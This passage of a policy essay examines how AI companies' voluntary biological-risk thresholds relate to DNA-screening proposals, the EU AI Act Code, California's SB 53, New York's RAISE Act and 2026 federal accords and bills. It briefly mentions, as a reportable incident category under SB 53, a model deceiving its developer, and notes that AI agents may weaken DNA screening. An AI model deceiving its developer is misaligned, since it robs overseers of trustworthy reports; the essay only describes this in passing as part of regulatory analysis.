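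Certification could also help a malicious private buyer work out which suppliers aren't certified, since researchers have to know which ones are. That would undermine the uncertainty Sentinel Bio wants to preserve. A law covering every supplier would largely solve the problem, because no uncertified supplier could lawfully sell in the US.

The executives asked for a screening law this session, but Congress has not passed one and is very unlikely to do so. AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists one co-sponsor and no action on the Senate bill after its introduction. In mid-November NTI was urging Congress to merge the Senate bill with H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

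### Asking for rules on another industry

In their letter, the AI executives asked Congress to regulate companies that sell DNA but did not ask for rules on companies that sell AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez came close to this objection by describing the danger as one that the AI companies' "own technology has helped create". DNA suppliers would have to pay for software, specialists and audits, and would risk fines, while the AI companies would pay nothing. The AI companies might even benefit if legislators felt less need to restrict models once they had secured the DNA supply.

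DNA makers signed too, which shows that the AI companies were not simply pushing a burden onto an unwilling industry. But some of the suppliers that signed already screen orders, so a law would cost them little while raising costs for cheaper rivals. The head of Aclid, which sells screening software, also signed. Hopkins counts regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the companies it is meant to control, among the risks of mandatory screening.

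A commercial motive doesn't make the proposal wrong. A law can reasonably remove a supplier's price advantage if it comes from skipping a safety check. But suppliers that don't screen would bear most of the new cost, and we can't learn their views from the signatures.

The companies' defenders can also point to Kapoor, Harris and other critics on the list. Their support makes it hard to dismiss the letter as an AI industry manoeuvre, but it doesn't mean they think screening is enough or that AI companies need no rules. The signatories described themselves as having "a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy". A request for rules on models would probably have split them, so leaving it out may have been necessary to form such a broad coalition.

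The best reply is that screening works whichever model the attacker used. An attacker blocked by one company's model can try another, but might still have to buy DNA from the same suppliers.

However, progress in AI affects how well screening works. Monrad and colleagues warn that, because of what AI agents can now do, many current screening methods may be inadequate without further changes. They add that newer techniques for assembling DNA mean that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. They are optimistic about the fixes under development, but accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would give it lower priority if it did. Their warning deserves to be taken seriously because they are among the field's main supporters. If AI models can make suppliers' checks less effective, the companies that build the models are partly responsible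 for the problem.

Screening also can't catch someone who doesn't need to order DNA. Gronvall pointed out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and called screening one tool among many. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, makes separate recommendations for general-purpose AI models and synthesis screening in its section on prevention.

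So the objection is a good reason to ask more of the AI companies, but not to oppose screening. The executives were right to ask for it, and the request demanded very little of them. They could have made it more convincing by adding a promise about their own products, for example that each company's agents would order DNA only from suppliers that screen. That wouldn't have required an act of Congress.

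## What the common position did to public policy, 2023 to 2026

While the Forum's members were agreeing on tests and thresholds, lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento, Albany and Washington were writing rules for AI models. If the common position strengthened public policy, we would expect those rules to use its concepts, such as capability thresholds and uplift, and to add duties and outside checks that a voluntary body can't impose. If it forestalled policy, we would expect to find someone citing voluntary rules as a reason not to legislate, or laws that let the companies set the standard.

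Both predictions could come true if a law required every company to have a biological threshold but let each company choose where to set it. A law that resembles a Forum brief may not have been influenced by the Forum, since both could have copied something older. A citation, or a change to a draft made at the Forum's request, would be better evidence of influence.

### Where the ideas came from

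The Forum's main ideas were circulating before it published anything on biology. In June 2023, a month before the Forum existed, the Oxford researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished AI that lowers barriers for untrained people from AI that increases the maximum possible harm. Anthropic published a policy based on capability thresholds that September. EU negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, a year before the Forum's first biological brief, and the Act's recitals include a warning that models could lower the barriers to developing weapons.

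Capability thresholds also spread beyond the Forum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists these thresholds first among the common elements. Six of the 12 companies are Forum members, and the others include Cohere, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

So a law that requires capability thresholds is weak evidence that the Forum influenced it. Stronger evidence would be a law that adopted one of the Forum's narrower ideas, such as treating the low-skilled person as the main test case.

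### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding and puts extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are currently models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Forum regards computing power as a first filter at best, and the Act uses it roughly that way, to identify which companies have the extra duties. ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* lists lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons among the risks these companies must manage.

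Companies can use the *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet their obligations. Its signatories recognise that they should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks". Each company sets its own biological threshold, but it has to define and justify risk tiers based on what a model can do, and check each model against them. The EU's AI Office then assesses whether the company has met its obligations, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof that it has.

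The Code is much stricter about verification than the Forum's briefs. Companies normally have to bring in independent evaluators, and must include at least five random samples from each relevant test in their reports to the AI Office. By contrast, the three company reports that Reed and colleagues examined in 2025 made no benchmark questions public. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

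Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, according to their statement in *AI Act Documents*. The companies could comment, as could many others. Five of the Forum's six members then signed the Code, but Meta refused, arguing that it went beyond the Act. Forum membership evidently didn't commit a company to accepting outside rules, even ones built around thresholds like its own.

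The most detailed criticism of the EU's approach to biological risk is GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026. GovAI found that companies still have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the Office can't easily compare companies' results. Companies have also concentrated on ordinary model releases and paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which may give selected users more capable versions.

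GovAI made nine recommendations, including that companies report uplift in a standard format and name a response for each capability threshold. The Forum had tried to solve much the same problem with its taxonomy in December 2024 and its threshold brief in May 2025. Some of GovAI's recommendations would have been unnecessary if those briefs had produced a common method.

The AI Office is also getting its own tests, which would make it less dependent on the companies' results. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, in a consortium that includes GovAI. SecureBio already had a similar contract with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The AI Safety Fund had earlier supported SecureBio's virology test, so industry money may have helped build expertise that governments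 now buy. This is a plausible indirect route of influence, but it doesn't show that either government uses the Forum's definitions.

Public policy has clearly influenced companies' safety frameworks, and a company writing one in 2026 had good reason to start from the legal texts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has headings for systemic risk identification, analysis and acceptance determination, which match the Code's terms and order. It also uses the Code's four categories of risk. A sample policy that METR (2025) wrote for other developers draws mainly on the Code, and secondarily on existing company policies and California's law.

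### California's two bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one that later became law. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for.

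Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework has to describe how the company defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the company chooses the biological threshold itself. Catastrophic risk under the law includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The framework also has to describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to use any. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

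SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but doesn't set how strict that framework must be. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that doubles novices' success rate, and a new model raises the rate from 8% to 15% (the numbers are invented). The company can release the model without the safeguards because the rate hasn't doubled. If the rate had reached 17%, doing so would break the framework and therefore state law. But the company could also change the threshold from a doubling to a tripling, provided that it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

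SB 53 still does more than the Forum could do with its briefs. Before the law, a company that abandoned its voluntary framework usually risked only bad publicity.

SB 53 also partly settles whether the baseline for judging a model's risk should include other companies' chatbots, which the Forum left open. Under the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a company needn't count information that people could get in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, so other chatbots aren't part of the baseline. That is closer to OpenAI's 2021 baseline than to Amazon's or Meta's, and it prevents some of the "risk creep" that the Forum described. But the exception covers only information, and a model's most dangerous help may be working out why an experiment failed.

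Under the law, a framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", along with national and international standards. A Forum brief would presumably count as a source of such practices. However, the clause names no particular organisation, and a company can comply by describing its approach, so the law doesn't require anyone to follow the briefs.

SB 53 doesn't solve the problem of early warnings. Companies must report incidents to the state, but these are mostly cases where a model has already caused injury or death, plus some where a model deceives its developer. A test showing that an unreleased model greatly helps novices would not count as an incident. The Forum's May 2026 brief left the same gap.

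### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar path in less time. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments replaced the prohibition with a duty to publish and follow a framework.

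The amended law is tougher than California's in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers when the law takes effect in January 2027, but each developer will still decide when its model has become dangerous in biology.

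In both states, lawmakers began with a duty not to create unreasonable danger and ended with a duty for companies to follow their own policies. Critics can fairly call this evidence that voluntary policies forestalled stricter laws, since the weaker version was possible only because companies already had such policies. But the Forum was one of several sources of those policies, and the lobbying came from individual companies, investors and trade groups. Lawmakers also copied one another, which is a simpler explanation of why state laws look alike. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in March 2026 that Democratic state legislators were sharing bill language and discussing industry lobbying in a private group chat.

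### The Forum's submissions and federal policy

The Forum's most direct chance to influence the US government came when NIST asked for comments on its guidance on the misuse of AI models. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) describes the first draft, from July 2024, as setting out voluntary best practices. In a letter of 9 September, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) commended NIST's AI safety institute for the draft.

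The second draft, NIST (2025), came out in January and kept the guidance voluntary. It covers the whole life of a model, from working out who might misuse it to deciding what to disclose. It has more detail on chemical and biological misuse than the first draft and puts more emphasis on marginal rather than absolute risk, a choice the Forum had raised in August 2024. But more than 70 people and organisations commented on the first draft, and defenders of open-weight models had pressed for a marginal standard for their own reasons. The Forum may have influenced the second draft, but the dates don't establish that it did.

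The Forum also adapted its language to the administration in office. Its letter to NIST under President Biden described the Forum as dedicated to the "safe development and deployment" of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), sent to the Trump administration on 14 March as advice on the coming AI Action Plan, changed this to "secure development and deployment" and moved national security to the front.

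The administration's plan, published in July 2025, said CAISI should evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with the companies, but it set no biological threshold and gave AI developers no new duties. By contrast, federally funded institutions would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government was to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan thus rejected voluntary compliance for DNA orders while keeping it for AI models, a distinction the chief executives' letter also made nearly a year later.

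| Measure | Who sets the biological threshold | Who verifies | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The company, with a justification | The AI Office, with independent evaluators in most cases | Binding Act, voluntary Code |
| California, SB 53 | The company | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can sue | Binding |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company | A new state office | Binding from January 2027 |
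| NIST's draft guidance | The company | Nobody | Voluntary |
| AI Action Plan | Nobody | CAISI, if the company takes part | Voluntary for AI developers |

The table partly supports both claims. All three laws use capability thresholds and add penalties that the Forum lacks, which fits the claim of strengthening. But none of the five measures contains a biological threshold written by a government, which is consistent with the other claim.

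### Self-policing as Washington's answer

OpenAI came close to offering voluntary rules as a substitute for law in August 2025, when it suggested to Newsom that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 became law without any such general exemption. OpenAI was speaking for itself, and neither the Code nor the federal agreements were Forum documents.

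In 2026 the federal government made voluntary arrangements its main policy. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would not publish its framework for pre-release vetting of frontier models, and that only companies that chose to take part would know the details. If that framework contains a biological threshold, the public can't compare it with the Forum's.

On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page pact "formalizes industry self-regulation as Washington's response" to a run of AI safety failures. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord morally binding.

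*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the accord asks companies for internal controls that track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology. A dedicated team should manage the controls, an outside auditor should check them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the work. The companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

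The Forum had already been bringing companies together to discuss standards for more than three years. Four of its six members signed the accord, all but Amazon and Microsoft. The White House's request that the companies start meeting about standards suggests that it did not regard the Forum's briefs as the industry's settled standards.

The accord is the best evidence that voluntary rules in general forestall binding ones. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. But it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". It also did not stop members of Congress from proposing stronger bills within ten weeks.

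Federal preemption is a separate matter, but combined with voluntary standards it could leave less binding law than before. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI, but not how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

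In return, large developers would have had to write and follow risk plans and report critical incidents. CAISI would have received $100 million a year to produce voluntary standards (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). Outside verifiers would have looked for hazards, and a developer that failed to report one could have faced a penalty of $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the audits would endanger trade secrets. The draft had stronger checks than SB 53, but it would have let companies set the biological threshold and stopped states from setting one.

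### What happened in the chemical industry

Economists have studied Responsible Care, an older case of rivals writing safety rules together. The US chemical industry's trade association adopted the programme in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Companies had to join it to remain members of the association, and they promised to follow detailed codes on matters such as pollution, transport and plant safety. In its early years the programme had no mandatory outside audits and no real penalties for companies that fell short.

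King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that US factories must report to the government. They adjusted for differences such as plant size and products. Members tended to be dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while doing little.

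Companies that join the programme may differ from those that don't, so the comparison could mislead. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using regulatory pressures that made companies more likely to join but should not have directly affected a given plant's pollution. They found that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% on average, compared with similar plants outside the programme.

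In a companion study, the same two economists got a much better result for accidents, finding that taking part cut their likelihood by roughly two-thirds. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. A joint code may work better when it helps companies do what already serves their interests.

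AI-assisted bioterrorism falls between the two. The victims would mostly be strangers, as with pollution, but an attack traced to a particular chatbot could ruin its maker. Companies therefore have a strong reason to prevent a disaster that investigators could link to them, but less reason to prevent a small addition to a danger that many models share.

The comparison has other limits. The Forum has six members, which can watch one another more easily than the well over 100 members of Responsible Care could. But the Forum may have even less effect on conduct, because it mostly publishes descriptions of what its members agree on, whereas Responsible Care set rules. Chemical plants were also already under environmental law, so the studies test whether unenforced codes change conduct, not whether they stop legislators from acting.

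Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) looked at that second question in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, companies clean up voluntarily when the threat of regulation is credible, and they do just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worthwhile. Consistent with this, toxic releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Forestalling a law isn't always bad in this account, because the public gets some of the benefit without the expense of a law. But the benefit depends on whether people can see how much the companies have done.

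AI differs most from chemicals in what outsiders can measure. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, only because a federal law made factories publish their emissions. Nothing comparable exists for biological risk from AI. Brundage (2026) found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, so the public can't easily tell whether voluntary effort has been enough.

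The US nuclear industry provides a more hopeful example. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators created an institute that inspects every plant and lets chief executives see how their rivals scored. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) credited the institute with real improvements, but the institute's warnings about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had little effect until the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987. The chemical industry later strengthened its programme by requiring outside certification. Self-regulation in both industries relied on checks from outside the company, and in the nuclear industry it also relied on a regulator that could close a plant.

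### Did shared definitions make legislation possible?

The defenders argue that legislators could not have written these laws from scratch. A state legislature has few staff who can say what it means for a model to help a novice, or which tests would reveal it. By 2025 the companies had published frameworks with a common structure, which legislators could turn into a legal duty. Among members, OpenAI has come closest to making this case, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes that federal law build on the emerging consensus in state laws.

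Anthropic made a better version of the argument when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The bill would write into law practices that Anthropic and other companies already followed. Anthropic warned that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic narrowed its own biological thresholds in 2026, which suggests that the worry was justified, though SB 53 did not prevent the change.

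Laboratory biosafety levels are a good precedent for the defenders because they show that a shared vocabulary can become binding in stages. US health agencies have published the four levels since 1984 as advice, but funders and later regulations relied on them, so most laboratories now treat them as requirements. However, government scientists wrote those levels, and each level specifies the equipment and practices a laboratory needs, whereas the Forum's shared threshold has no agreed safeguards.

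In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint of the same title, Khan (2026) also points out that the blueprint's main requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. A law can require a company to test whether a model significantly helps novices, but the trial with 153 people could not rule out a doubling of success. Shared definitions help legislators write a duty, but they don't give a regulator a way to check whether a company has met it.

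In September 2026, consumer and AI safety groups urged the Senate to let the government set mandatory standards and require independent audits. They argued that under voluntary transparency, companies disclose only what they choose to, and they wanted states to remain free to go further than Congress. Their objection applies to SB 53 as much as to the Forum, because both let developers decide what the standard contains.

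Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, objects to when these decisions are made. The accord leaves companies largely responsible for judging when a risk has become serious enough to act on. Panjabi recalls a 2023 alert about bird flu in Cambodia. The White House team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, so it could calmly decide that this case was not one. By contrast, warnings that AI models had crossed a biological threshold led to no action because nobody had decided beforehand how to respond.

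Panjabi proposes three triggers:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. This calls for independent testers to examine models before release.
- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for ways to watermark and trace the output of biological design tools.
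- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. This calls for more screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

It is easier to tell when one of these triggers has occurred than when a model has met the Forum's threshold, which depends on the word "significant". The actions fit the triggers less well, because independent testing and tracing are mostly ways to find out that a trigger has occurred, so they would have to be in place beforehand. Panjabi doesn't say what should happen to the model afterwards, for example whether its maker must withdraw it. GovAI recommends that companies attach a named response to each threshold, which would fill that gap. The Forum's members could agree on such responses without waiting for a law, though antitrust law would make it safer to agree on safeguards than on delays.

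### The bills of December 2026

Congress moved towards government-set standards in September, when senators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could have asked a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

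In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono responded that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules (*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, 2026).

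By early December the leading proposals had dropped that condition. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
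| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The government, by licensing each release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the clearest break with the approach of SB 53, because a company could no longer comply by meeting a threshold it had set itself. It is the only one of the three with support from both parties. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, and several generations of models could appear in that time at the pace of 2026.

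The administration also asked for more than the accord had. Its task force on AI, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as a formal version of what the administration in effect already does. The spread of AI incidents over the summer explains this shift better than anything the Forum published.

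*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which appeared in November 2026 and names no author, makes the most direct case against company-set thresholds. It objects that "companies are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous" and how much protection is enough. It proposes that the national laboratories, NIST, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies publish a common scale of hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction among other dangers. Each level would have its own required safeguards, as biosafety levels do. Federal examiners based inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched the risk.

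The agencies would have to settle what the Forum's members left open in May 2025, including the baseline and the meaning of "significant". They could start from the companies' wordings, which the Forum collected, but they would have to choose one wording. They would also need better measurements than the companies have published, and would have only six months to get them.
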